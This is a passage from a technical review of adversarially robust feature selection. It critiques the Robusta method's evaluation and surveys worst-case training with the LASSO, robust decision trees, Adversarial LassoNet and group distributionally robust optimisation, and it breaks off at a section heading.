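Overall accuracy also doesn't show which emails the filter gets wrong. If the test emails have the same share of spam as the full table, 68.03% could mean that the filter accepts all the legitimate mail and catches 19% of the altered spam, or that it catches all the altered spam and accepts 47% of the legitimate mail. A mail provider would want to know which is true, and the published results don't show this.

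### How common attacks must be

Robusta gives up clean accuracy to gain accuracy under attack, so whether it is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of the inputs is attacked and the rest are clean. A model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

Setting this equal for two models gives the break-even share:

p = clean loss / (clean loss + gain under attack).

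On Spambase, Robusta is 14.43 points less accurate than stable selection on clean emails and 49.93 points more accurate on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher when more than about 22% of emails are attacked (14.43/64.36). The table below compares Robusta with the method that has the highest clean accuracy among the alternatives in each test. When attacks are common enough for Robusta to be more accurate overall than that method, it is also more accurate than all the others.

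| Test | Rival | Clean loss (points) | Gain under PGD (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Stable selection | 14.43 | 49.93 | 22% |
| Isolet | Stable selection | 9.71 | 22.04 | 31% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Concrete autoencoder | 1.45 | 5.26 | 22% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Concrete autoencoder | 1.53 | 17.77 | 8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Concrete autoencoder | 1.54 | 13.44 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Concrete autoencoder | 3.52 | 22.45 | 14% |

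These shares are high for many applications. If one email in 20 were an attack, accuracy on Spambase would be 88.0% with stable selection and 76.8% with Robusta.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers alter spam and legitimate mail in proportion to how often each occurs. Real spammers alter only spam. If they altered all of it, 39.4% of the mail in Spambase would be attacked. That is well above the break-even share of 22%, but that share wouldn't apply because every attacked email would be spam. Calculating the break-even share for spam-only attacks requires the accuracy on attacked spam alone.

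### Corrected averages

Wang and colleagues also rank the methods by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, which is the overall accuracy if half of all inputs are attacked. A copying error in their table of averages puts the three MNIST values for mutual information, which has no column there, in the LASSO column. At a budget of 0.2, for example, the LASSO's average is (94.54 + 38.27)/2 = 66.41, but the table gives mutual information's average, (54.65 + 16.44)/2 = 35.55.

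| MNIST budget | LASSO, as printed | LASSO, corrected | Concrete autoencoder | Robusta | Robusta's lead, as printed | Robusta's lead, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.29 | 86.19 | 87.57 | 89.48 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 35.55 | 66.41 | 62.17 | 70.29 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 32.58 | 54.36 | 50.95 | 56.90 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

After the correction, Robusta still has the highest average in every test, but its lead at the two larger budgets shrinks by more than half. LASSO, which appeared to do very poorly on MNIST in the printed table, has the second-highest average at both of those budgets.

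The Isolet row has a smaller error: stable selection's average should be 58.84, not 59.50. The printed number equals mutual information's clean accuracy on Isolet, so it may be another copying error. The correction doesn't change Robusta's lead of 5.3 points, which is measured against the next-best method, the LASSO, with an average of 59.70.

The spreads in the appendix are mostly small compared with these gaps. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, Robusta's accuracy under PGD is 18.11 ± 1.76 and the LASSO's is 14.14 ± 0.46. But the results use the best features from three searches, so the spreads can't reflect how much searches differ. A single run of Robusta will probably find somewhat worse features than the published ones.

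### An attacker who cannot see the features

The attacker in these tests knows the training data, the type of network and the training settings, but not the final network's weights. Wang and colleagues add in their slides that the attacker doesn't know which features were selected and computes the attack on a substitute network trained with all the features. The target network then classifies the attacked inputs using only the selected features.

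An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every feature by the full amount, so hiding which features were selected doesn't make the attacker waste changes on unused ones. The attack weakens when the substitute model gives the wrong direction for changing a feature that the target uses.

Suppose a spam filter uses four words, each with a weight of 5, and an email scores 0.45, which makes it spam. An attacker who knows the filter can lower each word's value by 0.03. The score drops by 4 × 5 × 0.03 = 0.60 to −0.15, and the email gets through. A substitute model with 54 features may give one of these words a negative weight, because other words already carry the same information. The transferred attack then raises that word's value instead of lowering it, so the score drops by only 0.30, to 0.15. The filter still catches the email and counts as robust, although an attacker who knows the filter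 can evade it.

Other studies suggest that using transferred attacks weakens the test. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that two image classifiers kept 93.3% and 88.7% accuracy under attacks transferred from a standard network, and that running PGD directly on each classifier consistently lowered accuracy further. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that attacks on CIFAR-10 transfer less well when the substitute and target networks have different architectures. In the Spambase test, the substitute had 54 inputs, while Robusta's network had four.

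Transfer attacks aren't always weaker than direct attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues' hardened MNIST network showed. They can do more damage when the target's own gradients are misleading. Robusta's results on Isolet also look slightly odd, with 47.18% accuracy under FGSM and 48.02% under PGD. The difference is within the spread, but PGD run directly on a network should normally do more damage than FGSM's single step.

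Robusta had an advantage in these tests, even though every method faced attacks from the same kind of substitute. Its Integrated Gradients score and the test attack both come from attacking a network trained with all the features. Robusta could therefore avoid the features that this attack exploits most, using information the other methods lacked. On MNIST, most of its pixels came from a queue that used the score. An attack on the final network might exploit different features, which would reduce or eliminate the advantage.

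Robusta's accuracy under a direct attack is unknown. On Spambase, losing another 7.4 points would make it no more accurate than a filter that lets every email through.

The budget isn't realistic for spam either. If the researchers scaled the word frequencies by dividing the percentages by 100, 8/255 lets an attacker raise each word's share of the email by 3.1 percentage points. Raising all 48 words by that much would add up to 150% of the email, though an attacker who changed only Robusta's four features would stay under 100%.

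### Where the CIFAR-10 gain comes from

Robusta's largest gain is also the hardest to credit to feature selection, because one of the two networks that supplied the features had been adversarially trained before the search began. A method that favours that network's outputs will produce a more robust classifier, even if it is bad at finding robust features in ordinary data. Wang and colleagues say that using both networks magnified the differences between features, but they don't report how many of Robusta's 30 features came from each network.

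The competing methods perform much like ordinary networks, with about 94% accuracy on clean images and very little accuracy under PGD attacks. Nothing led them to favor the hardened network's outputs, because those outputs are less useful on clean images.

The obvious alternative is to use the adversarially trained network without feature selection. The researchers give no results for this, but in *Less is More*, Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and attacked it directly with 20 steps of PGD.

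| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete autoencoder's features | 94.44% | 14.29% | Transferred |
| Robusta's features | 90.92% | 36.74% | Transferred |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, no selection | 84.68% | 47.33% | Direct |

The plain adversarially trained network is more than 10 points more accurate than Robusta under attack, even though the attack it was tested on should be harder. It is also about six points less accurate on clean images, so Robusta would be the better choice if fewer than about 37% of images were attacked. These comparisons are rough because the two teams trained their networks separately.

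Robusta seems to do better than switching between networks. Suppose a system sent a random 36% of images to the adversarially trained network and the rest to the one with the autoencoder's features. It would match Robusta's clean accuracy of 90.92% but classify only about 26% of images correctly under attack, compared with Robusta's 36.74%. So combining features from both networks may be useful, provided that Robusta's result holds up under a direct attack.

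Wang and colleagues don't state whether the attacker altered the photographs or the extracted features, but the results suggest it was the photographs. With features chosen by mutual information, accuracy was 49.08% under FGSM but 1.86% under PGD. A gap that large would be surprising if the attack had gone through only the small final network, as it did on Spambase and Isolet, where the two attacks gave almost the same results. If the attacker had altered the extracted features directly, the test would be weak evidence about real images, because the altered values may not correspond to any photograph.

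### Missing comparisons

The published tables have no row for a network that uses all the features, so readers can't tell whether Robusta makes a model more robust than it was before selection or only limits the harm. The slides suggest the second, since Wang and colleagues say there that feature selection affects robustness and that their method "mitigates the negative impact". In the paper, they conclude more strongly that simply selecting more robust features can improve robustness by up to 22%.

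The methods are also hard to compare with each other because they kept different numbers of features. Robusta kept 4 on Spambase, 40 on Isolet, 71 on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. For the LASSO and the autoencoder, the researchers searched for the best number in steps of five around Robusta's, so those counts are close to Robusta's but don't always match. Stable selection couldn't return a small set, so the researchers used the smallest it gave, which was 22 features on Spambase and 61 on Isolet.

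Stable selection may have done badly partly because it kept 22 features, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget can change all of them at once. The LASSO, which doesn't account for robustness, kept four features on Spambase and scored 55.36% under attack. That is 37 points above stable selection, or about three-quarters of Robusta's lead over it. But a small set isn't enough on its own, since mutual information also kept four features and scored 14.03%, the lowest of all.

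Searching around Robusta's number of features also left the rival methods untested at very different sizes. On Spambase, a LASSO filter with 30 words might be much more accurate on clean email and only a little less robust, or it might collapse like stable selection. Both accuracies change with the number of features, so comparing the methods at one size doesn't show how they compare at others.

WAFS, the wrapper method that attacks each candidate model, is also missing, even though it came out five years earlier and targets the same problem. Plain forward selection with Robusta's own reward would be a simpler comparison. Choosing four features out of 54 would take 54 + 53 + 52 + 51 = 210 training runs, compared with 4,000 for Robusta. If forward selection found equally good features, the reinforcement learning would be unnecessary on this dataset.

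The most important omission is adversarial training, the standard defence. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares it with feature selection for malware detection. The paper's selection method uses adversarial examples to find and discard fragile features, which left at most 1.9% of the original features. The resulting detectors were the most robust of the individual defences but worse at telling malware from harmless files. Adversarial training stopped about 95% of the attacks with no loss in detection. On that evidence, selection can compete with adversarial training on robustness but loses more accuracy. However, malware features are very different from pixels or word frequencies, so the result may not apply to Robusta's datasets.

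### Replications and direct attacks

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Robusta or a white-box attack on the features it selects. Most later work on the same problem does not discuss it. Meymani and Razavi-Far's 2026 comparison discusses three feature selection defences, including WAFS and the method of Ozfatura and colleagues, but not Robusta. They say the effect of feature reduction on robustness has not been explored enough. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues' review of defences also covers WAFS but not Robusta.

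Direct attacks on selected features are feasible. The third defence that Meymani and Razavi-Far discuss is a 2024 ensemble by Zhang, Li and Ren. It picks features one at a time for both accuracy and robustness, trains a support vector machine on each successive set, and uses a random group of these models for each prediction. Its developers tested it against white-box and black-box evasion attacks, using spam, malware and handwritten-digit data.

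Reporting both transferred and direct attacks was also established practice before Robusta. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gave separate results for each on CIFAR-10 in 2017, with the same budget as Robusta's tests.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would train four kinds of network on each dataset, using either all the features or Robusta's features, with either ordinary or adversarial training. An attacker who knows the selected features and the network's weights would then attack each one directly. Three comparisons matter most:

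- With ordinary training, do Robusta's features give a more robust network than all the features? If not, selection only limits harm that it causes itself.
- With adversarial training, do Robusta's features still help? If they do, selection adds something to the standard defence.
- Does ordinary training on Robusta's features come close to adversarial training on all of them? If it does, selection could save the cost of attacking the model throughout training.

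The same tests should include random feature sets, the LASSO, WAFS, and forward selection with Robusta's reward. Each method should produce sets of several fixed sizes, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 features on Spambase, so that 4 features from one method aren't compared with 22 from another. On CIFAR-10, one test should use only features from the ordinary network. If Robusta's gain disappears there, it came from the adversarially trained network.

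Because the Spambase filter uses only four features, a grid search can find the worst change to an email almost exactly, without PGD. Testing 21 evenly spaced values of each feature within the budget gives 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations per email, which a small network can classify very quickly. A filter could also be trained on each of the 316,251 possible sets of four features. Robusta's 4,000 training runs took at least an hour, and at that speed the full set would take a little over three days on the same desktop machine. The results would show where Robusta's four features rank among all possible choices.

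Researchers would also need to repeat each search perhaps ten times and report every result, not just the best. They should choose the features on one set of emails and test them on another, because the features that score best in 316,251 trials will look better on the emails used to choose them than on new ones. For spam, they should attack only the spam and report how much of it gets through and what share of legitimate mail the filter blocks.

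## Selecting features during worst-case training

WAFS and Robusta train a separate model for every set of features they try. For some models, worst-case training can choose the features in a single run, because minimising the loss under the worst allowed change gives fragile features a weight of exactly zero, which removes them.

### The LASSO as protection against disturbed columns

The LASSO, a competing method to Robusta, selects features during worst-case training, although its definition doesn't refer to attacks. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this in *Robust Regression and Lasso* for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Let A be the training table, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, b the list of numbers to predict, and w the weights. Least squares minimises ‖b − Aw‖₂, the Euclidean length of the list of errors.

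Xu and colleagues add an adversary who knows the weights and alters the training table. He can add a disturbance δᵢ to column i if its Euclidean length is at most cᵢ. He can't change b or any test data. The largest error he can cause is

max ‖b − (A + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖b − Aw‖₂ + Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|,

where Δ is the table of all the disturbances. The proof has two steps. The disturbances change the list of errors by −Σ wᵢδᵢ, which has a length of at most Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|, so the left side can't exceed the right. The adversary reaches this limit by choosing δᵢ = −cᵢ · sign(wᵢ) · u, where u is the list of errors rescaled to length 1. Every column's disturbance then makes the existing errors larger.

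If all the cᵢ equal the same c, the right side is the LASSO's objective. (The usual LASSO squares the first term, which gives the same solutions at a different penalty strength.)

A small example shows why some weights become zero. A lender wants to predict the losses on four loans, which are 2, 2, −2 and −2 thousand dollars relative to the average. One feature has the values 0.6, −0.4, 0 and −0.2, so it averages 0.1 for the two bad loans and −0.1 for the two good ones. The adversary can make both averages zero by subtracting 0.1 from the first two values and adding 0.1 to the others, which makes the feature useless. This disturbance has a length of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, so if c is 0.2 or more, the best weight for the feature is zero. A feature with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 would keep its weight until c reached 2.

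Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the LASSO can leave out a set of features if some allowed disturbance would make them irrelevant. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, also attributes the LASSO's zero coefficients to its robustness.

The zero weights appear because each column has its own budget. If the adversary instead has one Euclidean budget for the whole table, the penalty becomes c‖w‖₂, which shrinks the weights but doesn't generally remove features. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) lists a similar equivalence for support vector machines. Demontis and colleagues used this kind of result to choose their penalties.

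The cᵢ can also differ between features. A lender could set cᵢ to zero for the credit bureau's record and to a large value for declared income, whereas an ordinary LASSO penalises both equally.

### Training data and test data

In this theorem, one budget limits the adversary's changes to a feature's values across all the training rows, and the adversary could use it all on a single row. An evasion attacker instead changes each test input within a separate budget.

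The two objectives are still related. If an attacker can change every value by at most ε, the change to a column of n values has length at most ε√n. A LASSO with c = ε√n therefore also protects against that attacker on the training data. This is usually more protection than necessary, because the attacker causes the full increase in error only if all the rows have errors of the same size. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) compares the two objectives and finds them very similar but not identical.

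One difference appears when there are more features than training rows. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro and Bach, 2023) shows that every budget below a certain threshold then gives the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, so raising ε within that range doesn't remove any more features.

The LASSO's robustness to disturbances also doesn't make it stable, because a single row can determine both the features it chooses and its predictions. Xu and colleagues prove this with a table that contains every feature twice. They add one row in which the number to predict is zero, the first copies are all zero, and the second copies are not. With that row, the LASSO can put all the weight on the first copies and predict the row perfectly. Without it, the LASSO can just as well put all the weight on the second copies, but its prediction for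 the missing row may then be far off.

### Which features a robust linear classifier drops

A linear classifier is right when its margin, y(w · x + b), is positive, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and b is now the constant in the score. As in the FGSM example, the worst l-infinity attack moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, so

worst-case margin = y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

Worst-case training minimises the average loss at this reduced margin. The term ε‖w‖₁ has the same form as the LASSO's penalty, but it is inside the loss, so its effect depends on the input. The LASSO's penalty is the same whatever the margins are. A support vector machine's loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1. In the toy spam filter, ‖w‖₁ is 17, so an attack with ε = 0.05 lowers every margin by 0.85. An email with a margin of 3 still has no loss after the attack, so it gives training no reason to shrink the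 weights. If an email's margin is 1.5, the attack lowers it to 0.65, which gives a loss of 0.35.

The imaginary spam filter, with its independent features of variance 1, shows which features this removes. If feature i has a mean of μᵢ in spam and −μᵢ in legitimate mail, robust accuracy with weights w is

Φ( (Σ wᵢμᵢ − ε Σ|wᵢ|) / ‖w‖₂ ).

If every μᵢ is positive, no weight should be negative, and the top of the fraction is the familiar Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). Features with μᵢ below ε lower it, so their best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). If at least one mean exceeds ε, the best robust weights are therefore proportional to

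max(μᵢ − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives it for l-infinity attacks on linear classifiers. The paper also cites a proof that no nonlinear classifier does better when the classes are equally common.

This table shows how the weights of three features change with the budget.

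| Mean of feature | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 0.5, the imaginary filter keeps its strong feature (mean 1.5) and drops all 100 weak ones (mean 0.3). Its robust accuracy is 84.1%, compared with 9.0% for weights fitted to clean data. With ε = 0.1, the weak features are worth keeping, because all 101 features together give a robust accuracy of 99.3%, while the strong feature alone gives 91.9%. The features are selected during training, so their number doesn't have to be set in advance.

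If the attacker has a different budget for each feature, εᵢ replaces ε. In the earlier lender example, the formula gives the weights that did best, 0.3 for declared income and 0.9 for the fixed credit record.

A feature's noise affects the size of its weight but not whether the weight is zero. If feature i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², its weight is proportional to max(μᵢ − ε, 0)/σᵢ². A feature with a mean of 0.4 and almost no noise would classify clean emails almost perfectly, but it gets zero weight at ε = 0.5 because the attacker can reverse the sign of its mean.

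Worst-case training removes no features if the attacker's perturbation is limited in l2 norm. Dobriban and colleagues show that this attacker in effect shrinks all the means by the same factor, 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. When the classes are equally common, the best classifier for clean data is therefore also the most robust one, and it still uses the weak features.

### Decision trees with worst-case splits

Tabular AutoML tools often choose decision trees, which have no weights to shrink. A tree sorts inputs through a sequence of tests, each on a single feature, such as whether "remove" makes up more than a certain share of the words. Choosing the tests therefore also selects the features. For each test, ordinary training tries every feature and threshold and keeps the pair with the best score, such as the highest information gain.

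Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give each split the lowest score that an attacker could cause by moving every training example by up to ε. Here is an example with ten emails, one feature (the rescaled frequency of "remove") and ε = 0.1:

- Legitimate: 0.05, 0.10, 0.38, 0.39, 0.40
- Spam: 0.42, 0.45, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90

A split at 0.41 classifies all ten emails correctly, so ordinary training chooses it. But five emails lie within 0.1 of the threshold, and an attack that moves them across it cuts accuracy to 50%. A split at 0.625 misclassifies two spam emails, but no email is close enough to cross it. Its accuracy is 80% with or without an attack, so the robust tree chooses it.

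If only spammers alter their emails, the split at 0.41 also has a worst-case accuracy of 80%, because just two spam emails can cross it. It would then be the better choice, since it makes no errors on clean mail.

The same method can change which feature the tree uses. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points and two features. Splitting on one feature gives 80% accuracy on clean data and 0% in the worst case, while splitting on the other gives 70% in both cases.

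Finding the lowest score exactly is hard because k examples near the threshold can be arranged in 2^k ways. For information gain, Chen and colleagues look for the arrangement that splits the two classes in the most similar proportions. In the email example, the attacker can put two of the five legitimate emails and two of the five spam emails below 0.41, which reduces the information gain to zero. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, they check only four cases: no changes, all nearby examples moved left, all moved right, or all swapped to the opposite side.

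They tested boosted trees on 11 datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. They measured the average l-infinity change that an attack needed to fool each model, counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The table shows results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, robust |
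|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Webspam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.060 | 0.139 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

On all 11 datasets, the robust trees needed changes 1.15 to 5.18 times as large. The loss in accuracy varied a lot. The trees lost none on MNIST but 8.5 points on Cod-RNA, where the gain in robustness was small.

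These results don't include robust accuracy, and an average distance can hide many vulnerable inputs. On Cod-RNA, the average of 0.062 means that at most 31% of the attacked inputs needed a change of at least 0.2, the budget used in training. The attack also doesn't always find the smallest change. For ordinary trees that tell handwritten twos from sixes, it needed an average change of 0.168, but an exact method, which is too slow for large models, found that 0.064 was enough. Robust training raised the exact average to 0.315, so the relative gain was larger than the one measured with the attack.

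An earlier approach by Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data after each new tree, but this made the model less robust in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first trees remained vulnerable because they were trained without most of these examples. Their own method makes every tree robust from the first split.

Later methods let users describe the attacker in more detail. *Treant* (2019) minimises the loss under attack at each split and accepts rules about what the attacker can do. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that this flexibility slows training because an iterative solver must run for every split. GROOT, the method in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes the worst case more efficiently. It allows a separate limit for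 each feature and can assume that only malicious inputs change, as with spam.

### Why neural networks keep fragile features

Worst-case training doesn't automatically remove features from a neural network. A linear model has one weight per feature, but a network usually connects each feature to many hidden units, and removing the feature requires all of the connecting weights to be zero. Worst-case training penalises the harm that small changes to the training inputs can do, rather than the weights themselves.

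For example, two hidden units could contribute

max(0, 5x + 1) − max(0, 5x + 0.5)

to a network's output. At x = 0 this is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if x changes by up to 0.1. Training with ε = 0.05 finds no harmful change to x there, so nothing pushes the two weights of 5 towards zero. An attacker who lowers x by 0.2 reduces the contribution to zero.

The cut-off at μᵢ = ε also no longer applies to a network, because a feature can help the network on some inputs and make it vulnerable on others. Worst-case training of a linear model with a standard loss is a convex problem, so an algorithm can find the best solution, but training a network may not find the best weights even for the changes that PGD finds.

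### Adversarial LassoNet

A network therefore needs a separate penalty that removes features. The existing method LassoNet provides one, and *Adversarial LassoNet*, published in July 2026, adds a simulated attack to LassoNet's training.

LassoNet adds a direct connection from the inputs to the output of an ordinary network g:

f(x) = θᵀx + g(x).

Let θⱼ be the list of direct weights for feature j, one for each class. Training minimises the loss plus a penalty, λ Σ‖θⱼ‖₂, and requires every weight from feature j into the first hidden layer to be no larger than M‖θⱼ‖₂. If M = 10 and ‖θⱼ‖₂ = 0.02, no first-layer weight for that feature can exceed 0.2. Once the direct weights reach zero, the network can't use the feature. A larger λ removes more features, so training uses a series of λ values to produce feature sets of different sizes.

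The new method changes only the loss. For each training input, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one step of length ρ in that direction:

r = ρ · ∇ℓ(x) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂.

It then minimises (1 − α) times the loss on clean inputs plus α times the loss on altered ones. The single step is the worst l2 change only if the loss is linear near the input.

In the Gaussian example, an l2 attack didn't remove any features. Here too, the zeros come from the λ penalty, and the attack can only influence which features the penalty removes. The researchers also chose α by clean validation accuracy, with α = 0 (no attack) among the options, so clean accuracy still determines how much robustness training the method does.

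The main test used light-scattering measurements from 87 samples for lung cancer screening, with 1,264 variables per sample. The adversarial version reached 76.4% test accuracy, compared with 72.1% for LassoNet, but it used 256 features and LassoNet used 119. The difference in accuracy is 4.3 points, although the abstract reports a gain of 5.3%. The researchers also compared the two with similar numbers of features.

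| Features kept | LassoNet accuracy | Adversarial LassoNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 119 and 122 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 272 and 256 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

The adversarial version is 14 points better with the larger feature sets and 19 points worse with the smaller ones, a gap the paper describes as "slightly" underperforming. With about 120 features, it is hardly better than chance. These numbers are uncertain because a fifth of 87 samples is only about 17, so each sample is worth almost six points. The 256-feature model also detected 71.4% of the positive cases, compared with 85.7% for LassoNet with 119 features, which matters for screening.

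The main results table wrongly gives the LassoNet baseline a specificity (the share of negative cases it gets right) of 77.8%. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies on positive and negative cases, but the table puts both above the overall figure of 72.1%. Another table gives a specificity of 58.6%, which is consistent with that overall figure. The correction widens the lead of the adversarial version, whose specificity is above 80%.

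On six public datasets, with 50 features each, the adversarial version was 0.7 to 1.9 points more accurate than LassoNet. It was also compared with FISTA-Net, another sparse learning method, and Deep-Lasso, which penalises gradients. The adversarial version was the most accurate of the four methods on four datasets, and FISTA-Net was the most accurate on the other two. Some of the gain over LassoNet may not come from the simulated attack. In a separate test of different α values, the value with the best validation accuracy changed test accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.3 points compared with α = 0.

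The researchers also used ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colours are linked to their labels during training but misleading in the test. Accuracy on the shifted test data rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. The feature sets selected in different runs also became more alike. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, rose from 0.456 to 0.519.

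Both methods appear to have kept about 3% of the features. The paper reports a "support sparsity" of about 0.97 for both, which must be the share of features dropped. Its appendix defines the number as the share kept, but two sets that each contain 97% of the features would have a Jaccard index of at least 0.93.

These experiments measure clean accuracy, accuracy when colours change, and how consistently the method picks the same features. The method may help with all three, but none of the experiments attacks a trained model, so the method's accuracy under attack is unknown.

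### Compared with searching for subsets

Worst-case training usually takes far less computation than a search. A robust linear model needs one optimisation for each budget, while WAFS can need more than 100,000 training runs. In one test on protein data, Adversarial LassoNet took 472 seconds, about 2.2 times as long as LassoNet.

A linear model also comes with a stronger guarantee. Its worst-case training considers all the features together and can find the lowest worst-case loss on the training data, although accuracy on new data can still be lower. Robust trees choose one split at a time, so they can miss pairs of features that are useful only together, just as forward selection can. Adversarial LassoNet's theory gives a condition under which the gradients for different training examples become more varied, but no guarantee about the model's error under attack.

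A wrapper is more flexible because it works with any model that software can train and attack. Worst-case training needs a method designed for the model, and the features it keeps may not be robust with another model, as sometimes happened in Neutatz and colleagues' tests. A wrapper can also return exactly as many features as a client wants, while the number a robust linear model keeps depends on the chosen ε.

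Neither Chen and colleagues' paper nor the Adversarial LassoNet paper compares its method with a subset search that uses simulated attacks, so their experiments don't show which approach finds the more robust features.

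## Worst-case accuracy across populations

The worst case so far has always been the work of an attacker. But a model can also fail some of the people it serves when nobody attacks it, because a high average can hide low accuracy for one group. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), "worst case" means the lowest performance over several populations, or over a range of plausible changes in the data. With known groups, the quantity to minimise is

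max over groups g of [ average loss in group g ].

Unlike the robust loss used against attackers, this objective leaves the inputs unaltered.

Suppose a lender is choosing between two feature sets. Nine in ten applicants have a long credit file, and the rest have a short one.

| Feature set | Long files | Short files | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 80% |

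A search for average accuracy picks A, and a worst-group search picks B, whose average accuracy is seven points lower for this lender. B would have the higher average if more than a third of applicants had short files, so it may be the better choice if the mix is likely to change. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that the average loss is linear in the group shares, so the worst possible mix always consists of a single group. B is therefore at least 80% accurate for any mix of these two groups, while A can fall to 60%.

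Sagawa and colleagues trained neural networks on this objective, a method known as group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). At first it didn't help, because a large network can fit its training data perfectly. Training loss was close to zero in every group, and some groups had poor results only on new data. With a stronger penalty on the weights or earlier stopping, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

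*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that group DRO typically lowers mean accuracy, since it may give too much weight to small, noisy groups. A feature search has the same problem. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups and it is tested on 100 people per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 72% or 73%. The search may then choose features to help a group whose low result was due to chance.

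Routine data cleaning can also harm minorities. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) started with 539 features and dropped those that few people reported. Accuracy rose at first, but the lowest coverage of any group fell from 0.987 to 0.708. Coverage measures how well the remaining features represent a group's members, not how accurate the predictions are for them. An AutoML tool that used only the overall score would have rated this as an improvement.

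### Protecting groups and resisting attacks

Feature set B may still fail under an evasion attack, because its 80% accuracy was measured on honest applications. In the earlier lender example, applicants can fake their declared income but not their credit record. A variant of that example shows how robustness to evasion can conflict with worst-case accuracy across populations. Suppose the credit bureau has little information about people with short files, so their record averages only 0.2 among those who would repay and −0.2 among those who would default. All the other numbers stay the same, and the lender may use only one feature.

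| | Long files | Short files |
|---|---|---|
| Income: accuracy without an attack | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Income: defaulters caught under attack | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Record: accuracy without an attack | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| Record: defaulters caught under attack | 81.6% | 57.9% |

A search for worst-group accuracy picks income, which more than a third of would-be defaulters can then fake. A search for robust accuracy picks the record, because it catches 79.2% of attacking defaulters across the 90/10 mix. But the record is barely better than chance for people with short files.

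Training against attacks can create such gaps too. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced large differences in accuracy and robustness between classes, because it favoured easy classes over difficult ones.

Another cause is spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it, such as the water behind most photographs of waterbirds. They fail for groups that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show for linear regression that adversarial training with an l1 or l2 budget makes a model rely more on such features. If the model used only the real features, the attacker could use the whole budget on them, but adding spurious features forces the attacker to spread it out.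 With an l-infinity budget, the attacker can change extra features without changing the others any less, so the effect appears only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the real ones. The researchers also tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did.

The effect isn't universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that l-infinity perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its link to the label is only moderately strong, or when the real feature separates the classes easily. Their evidence comes from theory and synthetic, normally distributed data, and they measure the average of the group accuracies, not the lowest.

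The two worst cases can be combined by finding the worst change to each input, averaging within each group and then taking the worst group. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) does this during adversarial training, with each class as a group. In the lender example, income scores slightly higher on the combined objective (61.8% against 57.9%). A wrapper search could use this objective as its score, but the three selection methods described next do not, and none of their experiments includes an attack.

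### Choosing features by adding noise

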